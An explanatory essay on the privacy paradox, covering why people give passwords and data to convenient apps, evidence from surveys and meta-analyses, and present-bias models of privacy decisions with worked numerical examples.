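# Why people give convenient apps their passwords and private data: present bias and the privacy paradox

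## What people hand over and what the privacy paradox means

Many apps are useful only if they can access an account the user has with another service. A printing service needs the photos in an online album, and a budgeting app needs bank statements. Suppose a user wants her e-mail sorted by an AI agent, an AI system that can take actions for her as well as answer questions. She can paste in her password and have the agent working within seconds, or she can spend ten minutes setting up a limited connection. The limited connection lets the agent read and label messages but not send any, and she can switch it off later.

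*The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) reviews nearly two decades of studies in which people say they value privacy highly, but give away sensitive information for a small discount or for nothing, and skip cheap and easy ways of protecting themselves. Researchers call this gap between stated concern and actual disclosure the privacy paradox. One possible explanation is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate drawbacks and benefits, so that a person reverses an earlier plan when the time comes to act. On this account, ten minutes of effort matters so much because the user has to spend it today. Researchers disagree about whether present bias is the right explanation, and some, including Solove, think there is no paradox to explain.

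### A fact, a stream and a password

"Sharing data" covers at least three different acts, and the risks differ a good deal between them.

The simplest thing people hand over is a piece of information, such as a birth date, a phone number or a photo. The receiver can store it, sell it and combine it with other data it holds. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, points out that people often know a company collects their data without knowing that it can combine the data to infer their health, finances or political leanings, which they never disclosed. The information may also involve other people, as a group photo does. And the user can rarely take it back. Some laws let her demand deletion, but she can't control where copies have already gone, and she can't get a new birth date.

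Giving an app continuing access to a stream of data reveals more than sharing a single item, because the receiver can learn patterns over time. For example, General Motors' OnStar Smart Driver feature recorded where customers drove, how often they sped and how often they braked hard. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that GM had collected and sold such data from millions of vehicles without adequately telling drivers or getting their consent. According to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026), data brokers could then sell the records to car insurers, who could charge higher rates to drivers they considered risky. A stream can also include data about other people, such as the location of anyone who borrows the car. A user can't change her birth date after sharing it, but she can usually stop a stream. Stopping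 it does not recover the data already sent. GM shut the programme down less than two months after the *New York Times* exposed the sales, but the brokers already had the data they had bought.

Then there is the credential, a secret such as a password that lets whoever holds it act as the account's owner. Here the receiver gets more than data. With the password to an inbox, an app can read every message, write to anyone in the owner's name and, on many services, reset the passwords of other accounts. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a technical standard for connecting one service to another, lists what goes wrong when people lend passwords to apps:

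- The app has to store the password for later use, typically in readable form.
- The app gets far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit it to some of the data or to a period of time.
- The owner can cut off one app only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others as well.
- If an attacker breaks into any one of the apps, the attacker has the password and everything behind it.

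Changing the password is a clumsy way for the owner to revoke access, and it does not undo what the holder has already copied or sent.

The standard's remedy is the ten-minute option from the opening example. Hardt illustrates it with a photo-printing service. The user logs in with a server that the photo-sharing site trusts and approves the request there. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string of characters that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. The printing service presents this token when it fetches the pictures and never sees the password. This scoped access limits the service to certain data or actions, and the user can withdraw it without changing the password. The protection depends on how tight the limits are. A token that covers the whole inbox for an indefinite period still lets an app read everything in it.

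In 2023, attackers took login details stolen in earlier breaches of unrelated sites and tried them on the genetic-testing company 23andMe, where some customers had reused the same password, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Fines 23andMe £2.3m for Data Protection Failings*. They then used those accounts to scrape data about other customers who had signed up for the DNA Relatives feature. DLA Piper's *Compliance recommendations from Privacy Commissioners' report on 23andMe data breach* (2025) reports that the attackers entered more than 18,000 accounts and that about seven million customers were affected, or nearly 400 for each account. The stolen data included information on health, ethnicity and relatives, much of it derived from DNA, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*. The case doesn't explain why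 people give their passwords to convenient apps, since these customers had not done so, but it does show that one person's carelessness with a password can expose strangers' data.

### Why the benefit comes first and the harm comes late

A user who pastes her password into an app is almost certain to get a sorted inbox that afternoon. The possible harms are mostly delayed and uncertain.

Fraud can be hard to trace to a particular sign-up. The log-ins that opened 23andMe accounts came from earlier breaches elsewhere, so a customer would have had little to go on in working out which of her past sign-ups had let the attackers in. Price discrimination, where a seller charges people different prices according to what it knows about them, is even harder to spot. A driver whose premium goes up has no particular reason to connect the increase with a feature she switched on in her car. Embarrassment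 usually comes from a change of audience, as when a photo meant for friends reaches a colleague years later. An employer who turns down an applicant because of an old post need not mention the post, so the applicant may never learn why she was rejected.

Some harms come quickly, such as junk mail that starts within days or the embarrassment of sending a message to the wrong group. But harm usually comes later, and Cofone builds an argument on this pattern. He notes that in the standard experiments on impatience, people choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later, knowing both sums and that they can count on being paid. Someone who picks an unhealthy snack also has a fair idea of what is wrong with it. But a person who discloses data faces harm that can come at any moment, with a probability she does not know. That probability rises each time a company sells her data on or is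 hacked. Because it depends on what companies do after she makes her choice, she could not calculate it even if she knew all of today's facts. Cofone calls this structural uncertainty, meaning that she cannot estimate the risk because she does not know how her data will be used or what harm could follow.

Protecting data reverses this timing. The ten minutes of setup are certain and immediate, while the benefit, if any, is a fraud that never happens, which nobody notices. People also learn little about the risk from experience. Cofone suggests that they may reason that nothing bad has happened yet, so perhaps nothing will. When a harm takes years to appear, a first month without trouble is very weak evidence that it won't.

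### Where the term came from

The phrase "privacy paradox" goes back at least to Brown (2001), *Studying the Internet Experience*, a technical report from Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol. Brown interviewed twelve or thirteen internet users from the south-west of England (the text gives thirteen, but the table lists twelve), most of them at their own computers, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Privacy was one of several topics, along with how people kept track of bookmarks and whether they e-mailed photos to their friends.

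The interviewees complained about companies tracking them, and several used the phrase "Big Brother". Brown then asked about supermarket loyalty cards, which record what a shopper buys in exchange for discounts. All but one interviewee had such cards. When asked whether they minded the tracking, one answered, "Yes, but I want freebies," and added that it was going to happen anyway. Another could not see what a shop would learn from a list of food. Brown called this "something of a 'privacy paradox'" and suggested three possible explanations. People may worry online because they feel they have little control there. They may regard grocery data as trivial, unlike a bank statement. Or they may feel that a reasonable person ought to be concerned about privacy, and so tell an interviewer that they are, much as some voters hide their real preference from pollsters.

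The study was small and its participants were friends, relatives and colleagues of HP staff, so its numbers are weak evidence. The transcripts are still useful because they show how changeable stated concern can be. Interviewees thought first of fraud and junk mail, and raised privacy itself only "on encouragement". One of them, asked whether a particular shopping site was safe, said they had thought so, "but you're making me worried now!" Researchers' questions may create some of the concern that the studies record.

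Solove dates the term "privacy paradox" to a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne, who compared what people said they would disclose with what they then disclosed. In *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour*, a review of 51 papers, Kokolakis (2015) credits Brown with using the term earlier and Norberg and her co-authors with establishing it. Kokolakis also warns that the term has a second, separate meaning, the tension between personalised services and privacy.

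### Attitude, intention and behaviour

Brown and Norberg's group measured slightly different gaps. Brown compared people's general worries with their own reports of what they did, while Norberg and her co-authors compared stated intentions with observed behavior. Later studies measure one of these gaps or something in between, and much of the disagreement over the paradox comes from treating the results as interchangeable.

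Kokolakis distinguishes between privacy concerns, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If the user with the inbox says that she worries about how much companies know, she is expressing a concern, which is not tied to any particular situation. If she says that giving an app an e-mail password is a bad idea, she is expressing an attitude, which is a judgement of a specific kind of act. Her plan to set up the limited connection tonight is an intention, and what she actually does tonight is behaviour.

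The meaning of a mismatch depends on whether a researcher compares behaviour with general concern, attitude or intention. A person can care about privacy in general and still consistently judge that giving certain data to a certain app is fine. Solove's case against the paradox rests largely on that point. A mismatch between attitude and behaviour is harder to explain this way. Norberg and Horne (2007), in *Privacy attitudes and privacy-related behavior*, describe people who dislike providing certain personal information and then provide it for no apparent benefit. A gap between intention and behaviour comes closest to what present bias predicts, since the person had a plan and dropped it. But this does not prove present bias, because people also drop plans when they learn something new or were never sure of the risk.

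The way researchers record behaviour matters too. Many studies only ask people what they usually do or would do. Kokolakis objects that studies which measure only intentions miss an essential part of the privacy paradox, which is that people often don't act on their intentions to protect themselves. He asks future researchers to use evidence of what people actually did.

### The rival explanations

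Much privacy policy depends on why the gap appears. Solove describes one camp that thinks behaviour shows how much people truly value privacy, and often concludes that the law should protect it less. An opposing camp thinks biases and manipulation distort behaviour, and wants the law to reduce the distortion. Five explanations recur in this dispute, and more than one could apply to the same person.

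According to the present-bias account, the user pastes her password because the ten minutes of setup weigh more on her now than they did when she planned to be careful. According to the uncertainty account, she discounts a future harm because she can't work out how likely or how bad it is. She may instead have misjudged the risk, with a definite but mistaken belief that the harm is rare or mild. Or she may be making a reasonable trade, as in privacy calculus theory, which holds that people disclose data when they expect the benefits to exceed the privacy losses. Finally, she may be resigned, like Brown's shopper with the loyalty cards, believing that companies will get her data whatever she does and seeing no point in going without the freebies.

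## How far behaviour departs from stated concern

In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 81% of respondents said the risks of data collection outweighed the benefits. Cofone, who reports the figure, also cites Pew's 2023 survey and a 2024–25 survey by Canada's privacy regulator as evidence that people value their privacy highly.

Few researchers doubt that stated concern is high, but there is disagreement about how much of it carries over into behaviour. Some studies count how many people who say they are worried disclose their data anyway. Others test whether worried people disclose less than unworried ones. In one of the first experiments on the subject, roughly 96% of unworried people and 86% of worried people answered a nosy question. Worried people were less likely to answer, but most still did.

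### What the founding studies measured

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) reports an experiment held at Humboldt University in Berlin in December 2000. The researchers recruited 206 volunteers, almost all students, to shop online for a compact camera or a winter jacket. Volunteers spent their own money if they bought anything, and a lottery gave one in ten of them a 60% discount. Before shopping, they filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, which kinds of personal data they would reveal online. They then had to sign a privacy statement. One version said their data would go to a reputable European company and listed their rights under EU law. The other said the data would go to an anonymous organisation and that the researchers did not know how it would use the data.

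In the shop, an animated sales assistant called Luci offered to rank the products for each shopper based on their answers to up to 56 questions. Some were questions any salesperson would ask, such as how strong a zoom the shopper wanted. Others had little to do with the sale, such as how photogenic and how conceited shoppers thought they were. In an earlier test, 39 people had on average rated about a third of the camera questions and two-fifths of the jacket questions as relatively illegitimate. Every question had a "no answer" button, and the researchers told shoppers they preferred a refusal to a lie.

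The researchers then used questionnaire answers to sort the 171 shoppers with usable data. They called 30% of them privacy fundamentalists, people reluctant to reveal either their identity or their habits and interests. Another 24% were marginally concerned, and the rest worried mainly about either identity or profiling. The fundamentalists answered 86% of Luci's questions, only ten percentage points fewer than the marginally concerned. Only three of the 171 avoided the conversation. The harsher privacy statement did not significantly reduce how much people told Luci.

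Concern about privacy had a large effect on whether shoppers gave their home address, but only a small effect on what they disclosed in the chat. Before the questions began, Luci let shoppers enter a home address or continue without one, and gave no reason for the request. Across the two privacy statements, 27 of the 42 marginally concerned shoppers (64%) gave an address, as did 13 of the 50 fundamentalists (26%), the most worried group. Concern may have mattered less in the chat because the questions came one after another and seemed to lead to a better recommendation, while the request for an address stood alone. Later writers have sometimes gone further than these results allow. Cofone, for example, cites this experiment and writes that shoppers with high and low concern disclosed the same amount.

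Shoppers may have disclosed more than they would in a real shop, because a university laboratory could have felt safer and the researchers had told them that the search engine needed truthful answers to work. The privacy questionnaire probably made them disclose less. Marreiros, Vlassopoulos and colleagues found that people disclosed less identifying information after seeing news about privacy, even when the news was good, and concluded that privacy concerns lie dormant until something prompts them. The shoppers still disclosed a great deal, even though they had just answered a set of privacy questions and signed a privacy statement.

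Solove reports that nearly 90% of respondents to a survey by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags (2005) said they were moderately or very concerned about privacy. Among those highly concerned about companies collecting details such as their name and address, 87.5% had signed up for a loyalty card using their real details. Among those particularly worried about credit-card fraud and identity theft, only 25.9% used credit alerts. Among those who agreed that individuals should use technology to protect their own privacy, 62.5% never used encryption and half did not shred sensitive documents.

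These percentages cover only worried people. To tell whether concern affects behaviour, we also need to know what share of unworried people use their real names on loyalty cards. If nearly all of them do, 87.5% might even be low by comparison. Some of the other gaps may also have ordinary explanations. For example, a person who fears fraud may never have heard of credit alerts, or may doubt that they work.

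Norberg, Horne and Horne's 2007 study compared intended and actual disclosure more closely, because it dealt with specific pieces of information. *The effects of consumer self-regulation and risk immediacy on mobile information disclosure*, a later study of a mobile app, treats their result as strong confirmation of the paradox, but notes that participants in a laboratory probably see little risk in handing over their details, so they may disclose more freely than they would elsewhere.

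### Whether worried people disclose less

Some early researchers found almost no difference in behaviour between people who worried about privacy and people who didn't. According to Solove, Acquisti and Ralph Gross reported in 2006 that Facebook users' privacy attitudes had little or no relation to whether they posted certain information. Later researchers could combine the results of many such comparisons in a meta-analysis.

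*Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. Concern did not predict whether people used social networks, which fits the paradox. But people who were more concerned were less likely to use online services in general, shared less information and took more measures to protect themselves. The pattern held across genders, cultures and national legal systems.

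However, the link between concern and sharing was weak. In *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2021) give the meta-analysis's result as a correlation of −0.13 across 37 studies. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relation, and −1 means that one falls in exact step as the other rises. At −0.13, concern accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how much people share. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 54 of every 100 people with above-average concern would share less than the typical person, compared with about 50 if concern had no relation to sharing.

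So knowing only that the woman with the inbox worries about privacy is little help in predicting whether she will paste in her password tonight. A difference of four people in a hundred can matter to a service with millions of users, but it explains almost none of the variation between individuals.

Dienlin and colleagues think nobody should have expected a strong link between privacy concern and behaviour. People who worry about their health don't all exercise regularly. Someone who worries about privacy may still want the service, follow what her friends do or not know how to change a setting. Other people also post information about her, which she can't control. These are good reasons for a weak correlation, but the gap still exists, and they are possible explanations for it.

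A second meta-analysis, by Yu and colleagues (2020), put the correlation between concern and sharing at −0.06, which works out at about 52 people in 100. In a comment titled *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, Dienlin and Sun (2021) challenged its conclusions about the paradox. Both meta-analyses found a small but statistically significant correlation, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero. Whether that refutes the paradox depends on whether the paradox means that concern has no effect or that it has surprisingly little.

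Small correlations also help explain why individual studies disagree. Dienlin and colleagues calculate that a researcher needs 762 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.13. The median study in the 2017 meta-analysis had 300, and a study of that size would miss the correlation about four times in ten. Some studies that found "no relation" between concern and behaviour were probably too small to detect one.

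The most recent evidence is similar, though the correlations are somewhat larger for self-protection than for sharing. Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026), in *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, surveyed 1,398 American social media users. They asked how concerned people were about privacy from other people, such as a boss or an ex-partner, and from institutions, such as advertisers and government agencies. They also asked how often people protected themselves from each, for instance by limiting a post to certain contacts or by not posting things that might get them in trouble with the authorities. Concern about other people correlated at 0.21 with protection against them, and concern about institutions correlated at 0.25 with protection against institutions. In terms of the earlier example, 57 or 58 of every 100 worried people would protect themselves more than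 the typical user does.

Wang and colleagues report no evidence of a privacy paradox, but their averages leave room for doubt. Concern about institutions averaged 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, above the midpoint, while protection against them averaged about 2.5 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), below the midpoint. The two scales are not directly comparable, and people can be consistent without hiding every post. But even if more worried people protect themselves a little more than others do, the population as a whole can still be fairly worried and do fairly little about it. The study is also a single survey of self-reported behaviour, and people who have just said they are worried may be inclined to remember themselves as careful.

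### Following the same person over time

The correlations above all come from comparing different people, but the paradox is usually a claim about whether one person shares less when she becomes more worried. Comparing different people can give the wrong answer. Suppose people with public-facing jobs worry more about privacy than others and also post more because their work requires it. A researcher comparing people would then find that those who worry more also share more, even if each person posted less in the months when she was most worried.

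Dienlin and colleagues surveyed 1,403 people, a representative sample of the German population, three times at six-month intervals. Their statistical model separates each person's average answer from how far each of their answers departs from that average. This lets the researchers test whether people who generally worry more than others also generally share less, and whether a person shares less than usual when they are more worried than usual.

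People who were more concerned about privacy shared slightly less, and the same person shared slightly less when her concern rose. The second result is more informative because stable differences between people, such as upbringing, can't explain it. Something else may change at the same time as her concern, though, such as a new job that makes her both more wary and less active online. The researchers also tested whether a rise in concern led to less sharing six months later, or whether a rise in sharing changed concern over the same period, and found neither effect. Concern may work only in the short run, or six months may have been too long to catch its influence.

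### What a general survey answer commits a person to

Solove thinks that most of this research compares things that were never in conflict. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Surveys typically ask how much people care about privacy in general. A question such as "How concerned are you with online privacy?" names no data, no recipient and no use.
2. When people disclose something, they give particular data to a particular recipient, and they have some idea of what the recipient will do with it.
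3. At that point they are judging a risk. A shopper can value privacy highly and still think that this shop won't do anything harmful with her date of birth.
4. Her general answer therefore never committed her to refusing, and she does not contradict it when she discloses.

Solove gives the example of someone who sells a retailer her address for a dollar, expecting to receive some catalogues. She would not sell it to a stalker at that price, so the dollar doesn't show how much she values keeping her address private. He adds that people can value privacy for reasons that have little to do with their own data. For example, someone may care about everyone's right to choose whether to disclose personal data and still choose to disclose their own.

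In Zeynep Tufekci's early study of students' social media profiles, many participants listed their favourite films, religion and sexual orientation, whatever they said about privacy in general. But the odds that a man gave his phone number were three times those for a woman. As Solove reads the study, the women seem to have been trying to avoid unwanted contact, a specific risk that the general survey questions did not mention. That would help explain why someone would publish their sexual orientation but withhold their phone number, which is less intimate.

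Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum (2016), whom Solove quotes, object to the idea that disclosing data means giving up privacy. They argue that people lose privacy "only if" information is "ceded or disclosed inappropriately", and that what is appropriate depends on the setting. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor keeps her privacy, but loses it if the doctor tells her employer. Survey questions that don't specify a setting are therefore hard to interpret, because each respondent has to imagine one. One may think of hackers and another of advertisers. If a researcher then watches both fill in a form at an online shop, the researcher may be testing a worry that neither of them had.

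If Solove, Martin and Nissenbaum are right, more specific questions should predict behaviour better, and some evidence suggests they do. In a survey of 1,042 young people in Belgium, which Dienlin and colleagues cite, general privacy concern correlated at −0.29 with the intention to disclose personal information, while attitudes to disclosing it correlated at 0.56. That survey recorded intentions, so it can't show what the young people went on to do. Dienlin told Adriana Sofia Palloks of the University of Vienna that the researchers in the German study found strong correlations when they asked about concrete attitudes. Lancelot Miltgen, Crossler and Mahid got different results when they asked people about their intentions to disclose information as a whole than when they asked item by item.

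It is less clear how specific a question has to be. In Wang and colleagues' data, matching each kind of concern with protection against the same audience seems to have added little, although they credit their results partly to it. Mismatched pairs correlated almost as strongly. Concern about institutions and concern about other people both correlated at 0.21 with protection against other people. It may matter more that a question names the data and the act.

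The objection rules out much of the early evidence, including the Facebook comparisons and the finding that nearly 90% of people are concerned about privacy while many never use encryption. The loyalty-card figure is slightly stronger evidence because it concerns people who specifically disliked companies collecting names and addresses, though even they might have trusted one supermarket. The shoppers in Berlin had said which kinds of data they would reveal online, so the quarter of fundamentalists who gave their home address came fairly close to acting against a stated preference. Their answers about how they used their cameras are weaker evidence, because someone can be wary of profiling without minding a question about holiday photos.

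The same objection also weakens some of the evidence against the paradox. If general concern is a poor predictor of a specific choice, then a correlation between general concern and total sharing cannot show that people act as they mean to. Even a perfect correlation could not show that. If every user disclosed exactly three more items than she planned to, the most cautious planners would still disclose the least, so plans would predict behaviour perfectly even though nobody had kept to her plan.

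### When the question and the act match

To find out whether people depart from their own intentions, a researcher has to ask about an act and then observe the same act. Norberg, Horne and Horne did this, so the objection that stated concern and behaviour involve different things applies to better-known figures but not to their study. It also largely doesn't apply to Norberg and Horne's companion paper, because the dislike and the disclosure reported there concern the same information.

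Studies that compare people's stated intentions with what they actually disclose are rarer than surveys of general concern, and their results are mixed. In a 2013 field study described in *The effects of consumer self-regulation*, Keith and colleagues recruited people who believed they were helping to test a forthcoming mobile app and could register to use it free. Registering meant giving personal details to what looked like a real company, so the risk should have felt more real than in a laboratory. People's stated intentions predicted what they disclosed, but the effect was quite small.

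*Unpacking the intention behavior gap in privacy decision making* found the opposite gap with smart devices. Participants agreed to share less in a privacy-settings screen than they said in a survey that they would share. When making the actual choice, they also tended to list fewer benefits than risks, and the considerations they listed statistically accounted for the difference between the survey and the screen.

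These results may differ because each situation brings different things to mind. Someone who must fill in a registration form to get an app is probably thinking about the app, whereas a settings screen is almost entirely about privacy. This would fit the finding by Marreiros and colleagues that concern stays dormant until something prompts it, though none of these studies tested the explanation directly. If it is right, people may disclose more or less than they intend, depending on the situation.

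Observed behaviour also needs careful interpretation, because a person who enters a false birth date has completed the form while protecting her data. A study that counts only completed fields will treat her as careless. *The effects of consumer self-regulation* allowed for this in its experiment by asking participants afterwards which of the details they had entered were true.

Solove has an answer even to the matched studies. He argues that people make snap judgements based on whatever is at the front of their minds, so the same person may assess a risk differently on another day even if the data, the recipient and the danger are unchanged. Breaking an earlier intention would then be a change of mind rather than a contradiction. This seems logically correct. But it also means that the choice can change when the risk has not, and the user who planned to spend ten minutes setting up a limited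 connection but pasted in her password instead may well wish she had kept to her plan. Measurements of the gap alone can't establish whether she gave way to impatience or had no firm view of the risk to begin with.

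## How present bias can reverse a decision to protect oneself

The user with the inbox planned a limited connection but then pasted in her password. To explain that change, a theory must include impatience that grows as the moment of choice gets close. If her impatience had been constant, she would have cared little about a fraud that might come next year and had no reason to plan against it. Economists have a short formula for growing impatience, and Acquisti (2004) applied it to privacy in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*.

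### Why ordinary discounting never reverses a plan

The standard economic model of impatience is exponential discounting. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a future event by the same number, the discount factor δ (delta), which lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a pleasure worth 10 if it comes immediately is worth 9 if it comes one period from now and 8.1 if it comes two periods from now.

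Suppose that protecting an account will cost k in effort on some future date, s periods away. It will avoid a harm that would otherwise come n periods after that. Let h be the expected size of the harm, meaning how bad it would be multiplied by how likely it is. Looking ahead from today, a person plans to protect the account if

δˢ × k < δˢ⁺ⁿ × h

Dividing both sides by δˢ leaves k < δⁿ × h. The time until the decision, s, has dropped out, so a person who discounts this way reaches the same answer a month ahead, the night before and at the keyboard. If she is too impatient to protect herself when the time comes, she will not have planned to do so beforehand.

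Exponential discounting also describes everyday impatience poorly. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) imagine someone who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. Exponential discounting compounds that preference daily, so this person would weight the same day next year by 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, and care roughly 40 times as much about today. Hardly anyone cares so little about next year, yet many people prefer today to tomorrow by more than 1%.

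### The beta-delta model

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a different formula to study how people save. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised it in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones, and Laibson applied it to a single person's present and future:

U₀ = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the pleasure or displeasure a person feels now, u₁ is what she will feel one period from now, and so on, with displeasure counted as negative. U₀ is the total value she places today on all these feelings. As before, δ discounts each period of delay. The new term β (beta) lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of everything that is not immediate. It applies once, however long the delay. A person has present bias if β is below 1, and the formula reduces to ordinary exponential discounting if β is 1.

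In a graph comparing the two kinds of discounting, Laibson sets β at 0.6 and δ at 0.99. Something worth 1 now is then worth 0.594 if it comes one period later, 0.588 after two periods and 0.582 after three. The value drops by about 41% in the first period and by 1% in each later one, so almost all the impatience is about choosing between now and later.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of a person choosing in February between seven hours of an unpleasant job on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. She will almost certainly choose the seven hours, because both dates are in the future and present bias discounts both by the same factor, β. On April 1, the seven hours count in full, while the eight hours count as only 8β. If β is below 7/8, she now prefers to put the job off and work the extra hour.

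### The two thresholds

Setting δ to 1 isolates the effect of β, because the length of a delay then makes no difference. When the user plans ahead, both the effort of protecting herself, k, and the harm, h, lie in the future. She compares βk with βh, and β cancels out, so she plans to protect herself if k is below h. When the time comes to act, the effort is immediate and counts in full, but the harm is still in the future, so she protects herself only if k is below βh.

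If k lies between βh and h, she sincerely plans to protect herself but doesn't do it when the time comes. Ericson and Laibson (2018) derive the same condition in *Intertemporal Choice* for a person who plans to exercise tomorrow but naps today. Acquisti suggests that people answering privacy surveys are likewise thinking about protecting themselves at some later time. Their answers would then be honest, even though they act differently.

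The numbers in this example are invented. The user with the inbox needs ten minutes to set up the limited connection, so k is 10. Pasting in her password instead creates a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fraud that would take 25 hours to sort out. Her expected loss is 15 minutes, so h is 15. Let β be 0.6.

- **A week ahead**, the setup counts as 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the harm as 0.6 × 15 = 9. She plans to set up the limited connection.
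- **At the keyboard**, the setup counts as 10 and the harm still counts as 9. She pastes in her password.

She has learned nothing new about the risk in the meantime, and the setup takes no longer than she expected. She would still do it if it took eight minutes, and she would never have planned to if it took 20. The quick reward of a sorted inbox also weighs against protecting herself. If having it sorted a little sooner is worth another two minutes to her, protecting herself means giving up the equivalent of 12 minutes. That is still less than the 15 minutes protection is worth to her when she plans, but even further above the 9 it is worth when she acts.

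The thresholds also fit the survey evidence that worried people protect themselves only a little more than others do. Suppose many users face the same ten-minute setup, all have a β of 0.6, and they differ only in how much harm they expect. Those who expect harm worth less than 10 minutes of their time never plan to protect themselves. Those who expect harm worth more than about 16.7 minutes plan to do the setup and go through with it, because 0.6 × 16.7 is about 10. Those in between plan to do it but don't when the time comes. A researcher would find that more worried users are more careful on average, and that some fairly worried users act against their own intentions.

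### Why immediate rewards cause haste

Acquisti works through two invented scenarios, both with δ set to 1 and β set to ½ for people with present bias. In one, a shopper can join a supermarket's loyalty programme in any of three periods by revealing personal information. She gets a discount worth 2 when she joins. In every later period, up to the fourth and last, she loses 1 because the shop uses that information to charge her more.

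| Joins in | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Plain total | Value seen from period 1 with β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 − ½ × 3 = 0.5 |
| Period 2 | 0 | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | ½ × (2 − 2) = 0 |
| Period 3 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −1 | 1 | ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5 |

A shopper without present bias compares the plain totals, so she waits until period 3 and comes out 1 ahead. For a shopper with present bias, joining now and joining in period 3 tie at 0.5. Acquisti assumes she joins now, which leaves her 1 behind. This result is fragile because she would prefer to wait if β were slightly above ½.

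But if she waited in period 1, she would not keep waiting until period 3. In period 2, joining immediately would be worth 2 − ½ × 2 = 1 to her, while waiting for period 3 would be worth only ½. She would join in period 2 and end up with 0.

The shopper's choice depends on whether she foresees her own present bias. Economists call her naive if she does not, and sophisticated if she does and plans around it. The naive shopper believes she could wait until period 3, so for her the tie holds. The sophisticated shopper knows she would give in during period 2. She is therefore choosing between 0.5 for joining now and 0 for joining next period, so her foresight leads her to join now rather than later.

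O'Donoghue and Rabin show the same thing with a cinema coupon that is good for one film on any of four Saturdays. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. With β at ½, the naive film-goer skips the first two films because he expects to wait for the best one. On the third Saturday he takes the film worth 8, because half of 13 is 6.5. The sophisticated film-goer knows he would give in on the third Saturday, so he compares 5 with half of 8 and sees that he would go on the second. He then compares 3 with half of 5 and goes on the first Saturday, to the worst film.

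The loyalty card is an awkward example of this because its reward is money. Present bias concerns when people feel pleasure or displeasure, as O'Donoghue and Rabin stressed in their 2015 paper, and someone who saves money today usually spends it later. The example works better if the shopper enjoys getting a bargain at the till. A funny photo filter or a personality quiz is a better example still, because the fun is immediate.

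### Why immediate costs cause procrastination

In Acquisti's other scenario, the cost comes first. A person can pay for a privacy tool in any of three periods, and the price rises each period because more of her data is already out. If she goes without the tool, she faces an expected loss from an intrusion in the next period, and this loss also rises over time.

| Period | Cost of protecting now | Expected intrusion cost next period | The same cost with β = ½ |
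|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 7.5 |

A person without present bias protects herself in period 1, because 5 is less than 7 and the price will only go up.

In period 1, the naive person compares 5 with 3.5 and puts off buying the tool, intending to buy it in period 2. In period 2, she compares 6 with 4.5 and puts it off again. In period 3, she compares 8 with 7.5, so she never buys the tool and faces the largest risk, 15.

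The sophisticated person reasons backwards. She knows that in period 3 she would refuse to pay 8, because 15 a period later would feel like 7.5. So if she does nothing in period 2, she will end up facing the 15. In period 2 that also feels like 7.5, which is more than the 6 she would have to pay then, so she will act. In period 1 she expects this, and 6 next period feels like 3, which is less than 5 now, so she waits and protects herself in period 2.

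These comparisons leave out the intrusion a person risks by waiting. Someone who waits in period 1 and buys the tool in period 2 pays 6 and is also exposed to an intrusion expected to cost 7. If she counts both in full, waiting feels like half of 13, or 6.5. That is more than the 5 she would pay now, so she would protect herself at once, whether she was naive or sophisticated.

The example from O'Donoghue and Rabin that inspired this scenario does not have the problem. A writer must finish a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film, and the films are again worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. All he loses by waiting is a better film later. The naive writer always thinks he will do the report next week, since 3 is more than half of 5, 5 is more than half of 8 and 8 is more than half of 13, so he ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated writer does the report on the second Saturday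 because he knows he would otherwise leave it until the last.

This kind of delay may matter more for privacy than the original choice to paste in a password. Suppose the user has pasted in her password and means to switch to the limited connection soon. Each day the app keeps her password adds expected harm equivalent to 0.1 minutes of her time. Doing the ten-minute setup today counts as 10, while doing it tomorrow counts as 0.6 × 10.1, or about 6. If she is naive, she puts it off until tomorrow, then makes the same comparison the next day. After a year, she has taken on 36.5 minutes' worth of expected harm to avoid a ten-minute job.

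A sophisticated user knows that she may not act tomorrow even if she plans to, so she works out the longest delay she can accept. With these numbers, it is 66 days, since 0.6 × 16.6 is just under 10.

Now let β be 0.95, a very slight bias. The naive user still puts the job off every day, because 0.95 × 10.1 is about 9.6, which is less than 10. The sophisticated user accepts a delay of only five days. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this for tasks that people do once. When the cost is immediate, even a tiny present bias can greatly harm naive people but not sophisticated ones. If the reward is immediate instead, only sophisticated people can be greatly harmed by such a small bias. No similarly simple rule holds for tasks that people must do several times.

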